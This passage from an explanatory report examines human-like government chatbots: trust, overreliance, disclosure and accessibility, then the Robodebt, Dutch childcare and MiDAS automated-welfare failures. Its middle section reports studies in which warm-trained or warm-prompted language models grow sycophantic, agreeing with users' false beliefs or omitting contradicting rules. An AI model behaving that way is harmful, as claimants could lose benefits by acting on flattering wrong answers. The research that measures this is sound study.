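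The researchers randomly varied whether the assistant asked for more or less information, and whether it gave a plain-language explanation of its answer or none. Neither feature had a significant effect. On a seven-point scale of intended use, an explanation added 0.04 points in the passport story and 0.07 in the medical one, and the margins of error make an effect larger than about a fifth of a point unlikely. The average score was 3.7 in both stories, slightly below the middle of the scale, in a country where people are used to dealing with government online.

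People's opinions of the technology predicted their intentions much better. In the passport story, each extra point of perceived usefulness was associated with 0.75 points more intended use. In the medical story, that figure was only 0.19, and trust in technology was the stronger predictor, at 0.63. Trust in government did not significantly predict intended use in either story. These are correlations between answers each person gave in a single questionnaire, so people who simply liked the idea may have given high scores throughout.

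Alishani and Homburg did not vary human-likeness, so their results are only indirect evidence on personas. The results suggest that a name and a face would increase use mainly if they made the chatbot seem more useful or dependable. This effect would be just as strong for a chatbot that was neither useful nor dependable.

None of these experiments tracked whether anyone completed a claim or received a payment. The Norwegian conversations come somewhat closer, because Følstad and colleagues judged that users received useful help, which could be an answer or a link to the right page, in 65% of cases. But this does not show whether someone who asked anonymously about kindergartens, for example, went on to get a place.

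Atlanta's chatbot has the advantage that it can open a case. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of cases people reported through it rose from 836 to 1,069 a month, but that was still only 2.58% of all requests to the service. A city official told Zhou and colleagues that the case system automatically closes chatbot cases at a preset deadline, even when nobody has dealt with the problem. Residents who check on a case can see only whether it is open or closed. The number of closed cases would therefore be as doubtful a measure of success as the number of queries that the police assistant Bobbi "resolved".

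A better trial would give some claimants a plain assistant and others the same assistant with a persona, and then count correct applications, successful claims and money paid. Agencies already hold most of these records. They would need to link these records to chatbot use while protecting people's privacy, which is difficult for services that, like Kari, are anonymous by design.

### Who gains and who loses

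Human-like chatbots could help confident users and hinder everyone else, and an average would not show the difference. Kari opens with a request for short, concrete questions, but its face and first name encourage people to write as they would to a person. Thirteen of the 18 municipal staff had seen users do this or phrase questions poorly in other ways, such as spreading one inquiry over several messages. The chatbot then failed to understand, and people got annoyed. One user described helping a mother-in-law who had typed a very long sentence, and another thought that people who struggle with reading or writing would have trouble.

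This seems to have been a problem for a minority, since Følstad and colleagues found signs of misunderstanding in only 3% of the conversations. It is probably a smaller problem now, because newer chatbots run on language models that handle long and badly spelled messages well. But a citizen with low literacy still has to read the reply. A spoken reply could help, and short sentences would help whether or not the chatbot has a persona.

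Speakers of minority languages may benefit more from chatbots than most people. Alishani and Homburg found that people in Estonia who spoke Russian at home scored 0.28 points higher than others on intended use in the medical story, after adjusting for age, education and attitudes. They found no clear difference in the passport story. They did not test why, but one possible reason is that a chatbot spares people a conversation with an official in their second language.

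*Evaluating Inequality in Public Service Encounters in the Age of AI* (Ma and Eckhard, 2026) describes an audit of twelve chatbots run by German municipalities and job centres, designed to test whether they give different groups equally good answers. Across 8,640 test conversations, the requests stay the same while the imaginary citizen's gender, migration background and command of the language vary. Ma and Eckhard worry that a chatbot may give some groups worse answers. They also worry that developers who are anxious to avoid bias will produce a chatbot that gives everybody the same standard reply, including people who need simpler words. They call this "algorithmic rigidity". A persona could make this rigidity harder to notice, because a friendly greeting gives the impression that the chatbot has adapted to the reader even when its explanation has not changed.

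In the Estonian sample, older people were more inclined to use chatbots than younger people, contrary to the stereotype. A 70-year-old scored more than half a point higher on intended use than a 30-year-old who gave otherwise similar answers. But everyone in the sample had joined a research panel, which people who avoid screens are unlikely to do. A chatbot, human-like or not, doesn't make public services easier to use for someone without internet access. It may make them harder to use if the agency funds it by closing counters and phone lines, which is why there are proposals to require agencies to offer human contact. In Atlanta, one resident reports problems for neighbours who use technology less and text her to ask for help. The city's records will show her as a frequent user and leave out the people she helped.

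Gender is relevant to both the chatbot's persona and the citizen who uses it. Emma and Kari have women's names, as did the Australian assistant Nadia. *Gender Dynamics in 311 Chatbot Use*, a survey experiment that Ying Liu of Rutgers University presented in April 2026, examined how gender and chatbots affect people's views of how responsive their government is (311 is the phone number for city services in the United States). Gender biases among men lessened with chatbots, while women remained cautious.

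That finding is about perceptions, and it doesn't establish what happens when the chatbot has a woman's or a man's name. But if men judge a chatbot more evenly because they don't think of it as a man or a woman, calling it Emma might bring the old bias back. The women's caution deserves the same attention, because an agency that moves its services to a chatbot needs women to use it too. A neutral name would be easy to test in either case.

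### Nadia

Disabled people had perhaps the strongest case for a human-like assistant, and in Australia several hundred of them agreed to help train one. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support for people with disabilities. *Communication and business transactions*, a chapter of an Australian parliamentary committee report, records consistent evidence since 2016 that the agency running the scheme failed to communicate clearly and on time with the people it served. This made the scheme harder to learn about for people who already had a great deal to manage.

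The agency's answer was Nadia, an avatar that could speak, write and chat. *Cate Blanchett Voices 'Game Changing' NDIS Avatar* (Williams, 2017) reported at the launch that February that the actress had provided the voice. The persona had a practical purpose, since speech can help people who cannot easily read or type. According to Freedom2Live, a disability website, the agency wanted to break down communication barriers, and over 400 people with disability had agreed to join a "training crew" for Nadia's first twelve months. The developers had already trained the system to understand nearly 9,000 questions, using questions from current and prospective participants.

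The agency never put Nadia into service. By October 2017 work on the assistant had been stopped for several months, and the agency's chief executive, Robert De Luca, told senators that it was in a "holding pattern". The agency was redesigning how people join and use the scheme, and he wanted to know how Nadia would fit in and whether its answers were correct, according to iTnews' *Slow start for Nadia bot as govt pushes trials into next year*. He promised pilots over the following year. In December 2018 Nadia was still on hold because, the agency said, it had to finish reforming its processes and speech recognition was "still maturing". The agency would not say whether the pilots had taken place, iTnews' *NDIS' great bot hope Nadia takes more time off for stress leave* reported.

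Anonymous sources had given the national broadcaster, the ABC, another explanation. They feared that two public failures, the online census and the Robodebt scheme, had made decision-makers nervous of a third (Cotton, 2017, *Rumours swirl that NDIS's $3.5m star-studded AI-project has been dumped*). This explanation and the official account could both be true, since an assistant cannot usefully explain a procedure that its agency is about to replace, and a government that has just been embarrassed twice has good reason to check the answers first. The point about speech recognition is weaker, because Nadia could also write. The agency could have released a text version while it waited, although that would have excluded some of the people who most needed the voice.

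A parliamentary committee then recommended that the agency design a chatbot together with its users. The Australian Government (2019) supported the recommendation and planned to explore a chatbot late that year, after introducing web chat at the contact centre. Its response did not mention Nadia or the people who had offered to train it. *The Proof is in the Portal*, by the campaign group Every Australian Counts, urged the agency to get Nadia "out of mothballs" and put it on the website.

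Meanwhile the agency had improved its phone line. It moved the contact centre to a new contractor in June 2018, and in the second half of that year callers waited 28 seconds on average. The share who gave up before anyone answered fell to 1.5%, from 14.9% a year earlier, even though calls rose by nearly a third. These figures measure speed, and a quick answer may still be wrong or hard to follow. But the agency had used ordinary staffing and management to remove one of the delays that Nadia was meant to relieve, at least for people who can use a telephone.

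It did less for people who find a phone call difficult. Park and Humphry, who study digital inclusion, compared Nadia with Robodebt and concluded that Australia had automated a punitive policy while leaving the benefits of a more inclusive system "unrealised". Whether Nadia would have delivered those benefits is uncertain, because the agency never let the public try it.

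## Do human-like chatbots make citizens trust wrong answers?

The Australian agency delayed Nadia partly to check whether its answers were correct. That check matters even more if people are less likely to question a human-like assistant. The man who missed his pension supplement got a warm, clear reply, and he might have looked further if he had found the same answer in a bare list of search results.

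### Trust and overreliance

Citizens trust a chatbot when they expect its answers to be right and are willing to act on them. Whether the chatbot and the organisation behind it are trustworthy depends on how often the answers are right and whether anyone corrects the wrong ones. A new avatar can quickly raise trust even if the answers stay the same.

A citizen can trust the chatbot, the agency that runs it or the government as a whole, and may trust one without trusting the others. Someone who distrusts AI may still believe a chatbot because it is on the government's website. It is also possible to trust the housing office but doubt its software. When an experiment finds more trust, the meaning of that result depends on which kind of trust the questionnaire asked about.

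Trust is calibrated when it matches how accurate the system is on the question being asked. For example, a chatbot may be right nearly every time about passport fees but often wrong about housing benefit for people who share a home. A citizen with calibrated trust accepts its answer about the fee but checks its answer about the benefit.

People overrely on a system when they trust it more than its accuracy warrants and so act on a wrong answer. Researchers can measure overreliance as the share of wrong answers that people act on, so if people act on 60 of a chatbot's 100 wrong answers, overreliance is 60%. Ignoring a right answer may harm a claimant just as much, so an agency would do its users little good by only making them more suspicious.

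### What unchecked answers add up to

Suppose a plain chatbot gets 10,000 questions a month and answers 92% of them correctly, which leaves 800 wrong answers. People check 40% of the answers against an official page or with a helpline. To keep the sum simple, assume that they check right and wrong answers equally often, that a check always reveals a mistake, and that they act on whatever they don't check. The number of wrong answers they act on is then:

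questions × share wrong × share unchecked = 10,000 × 0.08 × 0.60 = 480

The agency now adds a name, a face and a friendly tone. The chatbot gets 13,000 questions and is still right 92% of the time, but people check only 20% of the answers:

13,000 × 0.08 × 0.80 = 832

Overreliance has risen from 60% to 80%, and people act on 352 more wrong answers a month. The extra questions account for 144 of these, and the drop in checking accounts for the other 208. The number of correct answers has risen by 2,760, from 9,200 to 11,960.

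That is nearly eight more right answers for each additional wrong one that somebody acts on. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the subject. A wrong answer about bin collection leaves someone with a full bin for a week, but one about a pension supplement can cost a year of payments. In this example, the persona does more harm than good if the harm from acting on one wrong answer exceeds the benefit of about eight right ones.

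These figures probably overstate the persona's benefit. Some of the extra users would otherwise have found the right answer on the website, and the experiments on whether personas attract people to public services give little reason to expect 3,000 more questions. If the number of questions stayed at 10,000 while checking fell to 20%, people would act on 640 wrong answers and get no additional right ones. The agency could compensate by making the chatbot more accurate. With 13,000 questions and 20% checked, the chatbot would need to be right about 95.4% of the time to bring the number of wrong answers people act on back down to 480.

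The example simply assumes that a persona makes people check less and leaves accuracy unchanged. Researchers have studied both assumptions, though mostly outside government.

### Do a name and a face raise trust?

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, over 90% of them American, ask an AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser came in eight versions, which varied three cues: its image (a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer), its name ("David" or "bot#156") and its style (chatty or machine-like). People then rated how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted its competence and its goodwill, and how risky it would be to follow its advice. Neither kind of trust differed detectably between the eight versions, and no single cue had a detectable effect on either.

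One reason may be that the cues barely changed how human the adviser seemed. The chatty style added 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photograph 0.20, while the name added almost nothing. Differences among the eight versions explained less than 2% of the variation in people's ratings.

People who saw the adviser as more human also trusted it more, especially its goodwill (correlation 0.59). Reani and colleagues interpret this to mean that the design affects how human the adviser seems, which in turn affects trust. But they randomly assigned only the design, so people who happened to like the adviser may have rated it highly on both humanness and trust, which would produce the same correlation.

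People who saw the adviser as more human thought it more competent, and those who thought it competent saw less risk in its advice. This indirect effect was largest among people who said they knew little about finance. Among people who said they knew a lot, a more human impression went with a slightly greater sense of risk overall. If the same holds for advice about government benefits, a persona would reassure the people least able to spot a mistake. But the effects were small, at around a tenth of a point of perceived risk for each point of humanness, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone would follow bad advice.

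Giving a chatbot a job title may not raise trust either. In another experiment, people judged health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or a general-purpose chatbot. They trusted the "AI nurse" no more than the ordinary chatbot, according to PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*. People seem to have discounted the job title once they saw "AI" in front of it. A government that calls its chatbot an "adviser" might likewise gain no extra trust.

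There is also evidence that a human-like manner makes people believe false statements. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University tested a chatbot called Aida on 477 adults. People were more confident in its health advice when it chatted in a lively, friendly way, even if the advice was false, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026). One false claim was that ginger may work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Nearly half of the people who had a tool for checking the claims used it, and having it noticeably lowered trust in the false ones, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Чем человечнее разговаривает чат-бот, тем легче люди верят его ошибкам* (2026). The researchers concluded that developers should make such tools easier to see and use.

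Neither news report gives the size of the effect, so it could be modest. The experiment is still more relevant to overreliance than the financial one, because the claims were false and some people had the means to find out. The two results are also more compatible than they seem. Style did more than the name or the picture to make the financial adviser seem human, and the Pennsylvania researchers varied style. If a persona does make people too trusting, the tone of its replies is a more likely cause than the name "Emma".

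Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders while they talked to it. Participants saw the chatbot as more human-like and reported greater trust. The conversations were about stress, a nightmare and how to lead a difficult team, subjects that seldom have a right answer to check against. An agency that offered such sliders might therefore gain trust unrelated to the chatbot's accuracy.

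Trust also varies with the subject. In a 2020 survey experiment in Japan, Naomi Aoki found that people would trust a government chatbot's answers less on support for parents than on sorting household waste. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to benefit them, for example with prompt and consistent answers, raised trust a little. Caution about parental support is sensible, since those questions depend more on individual circumstances and a mistake can do more harm. But the respondents had only read about the chatbot. Someone who has just received good answers about waste from a chatbot may be less careful when asking it about child benefit.

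A persona might also affect trust in government as a whole. One proposed mechanism is psychological distance, the sense of how near or remote something is. Most people see a ministry as remote, and a chatbot that talks like a person may make it feel closer and so easier to trust. A government might welcome this, but feeling close to a ministry isn't evidence that its chatbot gives the correct savings limit.

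### Knowing that it is a machine

Citizens in Norway seem to rarely mistake a human-like chatbot for a human being, as some critics fear they will. All 16 citizens whom Følstad and colleagues interviewed about the municipal chatbot Kari said it was clear they were dealing with a machine, and they expected it to give general answers rather than personal ones. Several of the 18 municipal staff also thought that users typically understood this. One recalled that some early users had perhaps believed there was a real person behind it, judging by their questions, but no longer saw much of this.

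The conversations the researchers analysed also suggest this, since most people wrote to Kari as they would to a search engine. Kari introduces itself as a chatbot in its first message, which makes it easy to recognise. The interviewees had also used it at least twice to prepare for the interview, so they were unlikely to be confused. People had written Kari's answers in advance, in a rigid format with buttons and links, and one member of staff said this structure showed that it was a machine. It is much harder to tell that a language model is a machine when it replies fluently to a long, rambling message.

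But people can know perfectly well that they are talking to a machine and still trust it too much. When the British government first piloted GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service noticed that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of wrong answers because they associated the GOV.UK brand with credibility and a duty of care. They weren't confused about whether it was human. They believed the chatbot because the government had put its name on it, and a face or first name would not have been necessary. (Whether the government is bound by what its chatbot tells them is a legal matter.)

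This makes the effect of a persona hard to isolate on a government website, because people may already trust the answers on account of the crest at the top of the page before they notice the avatar. The persona might then add little to trust that is already high. Or the branding and the persona could reinforce each other, if people believe the facts because of the branding and ask fewer questions because of the friendly tone. An experiment that varied both could settle this, provided it included some wrong answers.

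Telling people that they are talking to AI is therefore a weak protection against overreliance, and some ways of telling them may backfire. Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2024), in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, quote a chatbot reply that begins, "For an AI like me, happiness is not the same". The reply discloses that the speaker is an AI, but it also suggests that the AI has a self and can compare its own happiness with a person's. A notice from the agency, placed outside the conversation, avoids this problem. It could also be more specific than "AI can make mistakes", for instance by naming the subjects on which the chatbot is most often wrong.

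### What warmth does to the answers

A friendly tone may also make a chatbot's answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher first presented evidence for this in July 2025, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The final version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false.

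The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed a language model to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five language models on the rewritten replies, which means they trained the models further to write in that style. Finally, they asked the original and the warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

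The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on the medical questions. The article's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. When the user's message included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models dismiss the idea that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response".

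Citizens' false beliefs are often about their own rights. The woman who missed her housing benefit deadline might write, "I suppose I've lost my benefit because the form was late". A sycophantic reply would sympathise and agree without mentioning the "good reason" rule that could get her the money back.

To test whether warmth caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models also kept their scores in mathematics and, with one exception, on a broad test of knowledge, so the training had not made them less capable in general.

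Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations. They also trained models on the original replies without changing the tone, a comparison the Oxford team had not made. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. On the medical exam questions, for example, three models lost 2, 3 and 10 points after training on the original replies, and 3, 4 and 9 points after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between long chat conversations and short test questions.

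This weakens the Oxford result considerably. The cold training doesn't fully restore confidence in it, because cold replies are short and direct and may have suited the test questions better than ordinary chat does. In the second study, most of the damage disappeared when Shi and colleagues trained models on data that matched the tests, but on a test of honesty under pressure all three models still did worse with uniformly warm replies, by 9 to 23 points. All three did better on that test when the tone of their replies varied with the subject. The test has only 125 questions, however, and in the larger experiment warm replies did less harm on it than unaltered ones, so it is not strong evidence for either side.

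The results on prompts are more useful to governments, because an agency usually makes its chatbot friendly by adding a line to the system prompt rather than retraining the model. The Oxford team found that warm prompts also reduced accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent than with retraining. Shi and colleagues found that the effect depended on the model and the task. A warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. It raised the maths score of Llama, an open model from Meta, from 39% to 65%, but halved its score in medical reasoning. An agency therefore can't predict from another agency's tests how a friendly prompt will affect its own chatbot, and will have to run the same questions with and without the prompt.

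One of the prompts instructed the model to be warm when the user expressed emotion and direct when the question was factual. GPT-4o-mini got its best general-knowledge score with this prompt. This suggests that an assistant can be kind to a widow and still plainly state the rule on her late husband's pension.

The models in these experiments are now old, and results for other models are mixed. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested agreeable personas on 13 small and medium-sized open models. Agreeableness made some of them much more sycophantic and others hardly more so, and for some models an explicit persona reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. They were still often sycophantic without any instruction to be warm. A prompt that told them to put accuracy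 first reduced this in all eight, but seven of them then failed more often to give people the sympathy their situation called for.

In all these tests, the model had to answer from what it had learned in training. GOV.UK Chat answers from official guidance, which should prevent many factual errors whatever the tone. The guidance may do less to prevent sycophancy, because a model can be given the right passage and still leave out the part that contradicts the user.

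In the worked example, if the friendly persona added 7.43 points to the error rate, the chatbot would be right about 84.6% of the time. It would give 10,994 correct answers out of 13,000, still more than the plain tool's 9,200. But people would act on about 1,605 wrong answers, over three times as many as with the plain tool, and the persona would bring fewer than two additional right answers for each additional wrong one. The work of Shi and colleagues suggests that 7.43 points is a pessimistic estimate for a change of prompt, but the example does show that a small loss of accuracy can matter more than a large drop in checking.

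### Telling the assistant too much

People who trust a chatbot may also tell it more about themselves. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, Schlögl (2023) summarises an experiment he ran with Stock and Groth, in which 178 people answered a chatbot's questions about themselves. The chatbot appeared as a stylised photograph of a woman, a picture of a robot or a plain circle. People who saw the woman wrote longer and more detailed answers, especially when the chatbot asked about their greatest fear.

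The experiment also counted people who skipped or dodged a question. They made up 15% of the robot's group, 12% of the circle's and 10% of the woman's. That is only about ten, six and six people, too few to prove much. The longer answers are better evidence, although the participants answered in private and risked nothing by being frank.

A benefit claimant does have something to lose. Suppose a woman who gets housing benefit as a single adult tells a friendly assistant that her boyfriend has stayed most nights since she came out of hospital. A friend would be glad that someone is looking after her, but the housing department might conclude that she no longer lives alone and reduce her benefit. The department may be entitled to know, and she may have a duty to report it, but she should realise that she is reporting it. This is clear on a form because the question is specific and usually appears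 above a signature, whereas in a chat she can volunteer the fact while talking about something else.

How serious this is depends on the level of delegation and on what information the agency keeps. An anonymous information service can't easily connect the remark with her benefit. An assistant that gives advice on her case or carries out transactions has to identify her, and the conversation may end up in her file. Even an anonymous service can receive identifying details if it invites people to upload a letter from an agency, as America.gov does, because the letter will probably include their name and reference number.

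Kari's greeting tells people that the chat is anonymous and that they should not write personal information. But one municipal employee interviewed by Følstad and colleagues had seen "very personal questions", and some employees thought the human-like character encouraged them. They also saw an advantage, because a personal question can lead to a more relevant answer. The woman with the discharge letter had to mention her hospital stay to learn that it might count as a good reason. If a warning put her off mentioning it, she would lose the benefit.

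Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence about the user's mood to their test questions. When the user was sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models', compared with 7.43 points higher when the question included no personal remark. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. Shi and colleagues' objection applies to these figures too, though it doesn't obviously explain why sadness would widen the gap. An agency that counts how often its chatbot mentions the "good reason" rule should therefore include messages from someone who says she is ill and can't cope any longer.

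## How did automated welfare systems escape accountability?

When an agency uses software to make administrative decisions, a mistake can cost people money even if they never trusted the software, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer harms only the people who act on it. In the 2010s, agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan used such software to demand money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed little or nothing.

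### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each payment on that fortnight's income. For years the Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual earnings figures from the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted each recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

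In 2015 the Australian government began to treat a mismatch between the income a welfare recipient had reported and the tax office's figure as evidence of a debt. Software compared the two figures and told people to go online and explain any difference. If someone did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the tax office's figure, the software divided that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, recalculated each benefit payment and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty. The government planned to do this for 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. A royal commission later investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

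Robodebt needed no artificial intelligence. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) describes it as little more than the old matching process without the human investigation. But that investigation was the step that had established whether a person owed anything.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a financial year, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits with no income, which she reports correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 during the financial year, and it does not have to give more precise dates. The software spreads the money over all 26 fortnights:

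26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

To see what this does to her benefit, assume some simple rules (the real rates were different). The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight. A claimant can earn A$150 without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for every dollar above that. Someone who really earned A$1,000 would lose:

0.50 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425

The software therefore records an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, or A$5,525 in all. She owes nothing, but the department demands A$6,077.50, including the penalty.

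Suppose a man earns the same A$26,000 in the same 13 fortnights, but claims the full benefit while earning it and hides his wages. On A$2,000 a fortnight he was entitled to no benefit, so he owes 13 × 600 = A$7,800. The software again averages his income to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculates a debt of A$5,525. He gets the same bill as the honest woman, and it is wrong for both of them. They differ only in whether they earned the money while claiming the benefit, which an annual total does not show.

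Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount every fortnight and the employer reports the right dates. Carney notes that the departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of stable earnings. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford warned about the method in 2017. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had thought, "they can't possibly have done that".

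### What people received

The department sent its first letter to the postal address or online account it had on file, although some people had left the benefit system years before. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter, based on "behavioural insights", to make people respond online. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could expect the software to average the income of most of the others.

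Replying was not always safer than not replying. Some people logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the software would use their answer to calculate a debt. Anyone who disputed the figure needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's own website advised people to keep them for six months. Some claimants could not get replacements because their employers had closed, and others did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

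The debt notice did not explain the calculation. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. It was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, told Michael West Media that the authorities took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026). News reports from the summer of 2016–17 described families in despair and a young man's suicide.

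By Carney's count, the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

### Who knew, and how it ended

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing and asked the two departments to work on the change. Eleven days later, the draft proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. It also falsely stated that the government would keep assessing income as before. Cabinet approved the scheme without changing the law.

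Several forums could then have stopped the scheme but did not. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an inquiry in early 2017. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort", but at first withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed them, they handed it over with an explanation that the royal commission found to be untrue. In April he reported that the debts the scheme raised were accurate, given the information available, and ministers quoted his report to critics for years.

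Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge benefit decisions, cancelled debts on the ground that an average does not prove what someone earned. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each of these cases but kept averaging other people's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level for a clear ruling, though it could have. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants had little chance of learning about them. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it.

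Two court cases ended the scheme in 2019. In the first, the department recalculated the claimant's debt as zero, hoping to close the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and settled the second case, in which the Federal Court declared such a debt invalid.

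### Redress and findings up to 2026

In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Claimants also settled a class action for A$112 million, but the royal commission later uncovered information the settlement had not taken into account. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the package containing Robodebt was supposed to save.

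AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that compensation for people whose income had been wrongly assessed was due before the end of 2026. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed a law in September to stop the payments from reducing people's benefits. Without that exemption, the payments could have counted as income.

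The Robodebt royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison. It attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

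Neither official will face charges as a result. The commission explained in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because criminal courts can't use key admissions people made during its investigation. The power to obtain a full explanation therefore made punishment harder, although explanation and punishment are both part of accountability.

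### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software helped to choose whom to investigate, and officials made most of the harmful decisions themselves. The tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and adjusts the amount later. From 2013 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as one indicator of risk. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International found that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

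Besides the parents selected by the model, officials investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. They stopped payments and asked for proof, often without making clear which document was missing. A parent who could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share could lose the allowance for the whole year and owe tens of thousands. If officials labelled her as acting with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her an affordable repayment plan. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

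In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and parliament saw the memo only in 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the same group in August 2017. However, the country's highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law and kept to it until October 2019.

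A lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament and several journalists kept attention on the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which found fault with the tax authority, ministers, the courts and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned the following month, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. The government promised each victim at least €30,000. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

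### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to detect fraud. It had paid private contractors about US$47 million for it. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records, and could spread three months' wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, the same error as Robodebt but over a shorter period. A man who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would appear to have hidden wages in March.

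When the records didn't match, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Many people had found work and stopped checking the account. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take both from wages and tax refunds.

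The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had taken some part. Human checking may not explain the lower error rate, because the cases that reached an employee may have differed from the rest. But an employee's involvement did not reliably prevent wrong findings.

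Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that summer. It refunded about US$21 million. People who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also wanted damages, but the state argued for years that they could not claim them. Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2022 that they could, and the state settled for US$20 million, seven years after the agency stopped the practice.

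### Where accountability broke

Accountability in Bovens's sense starts with an explanation from the agency, but all three agencies demanded one from the citizen instead. Australians had to account for old earnings, Dutch parents for every childcare payment, and Michigan claimants for their state of mind. This saved the agencies work and left people who could not produce the evidence in debt. Carney notes that researchers now count the effort of correcting an agency's errors as an administrative burden in its own right.

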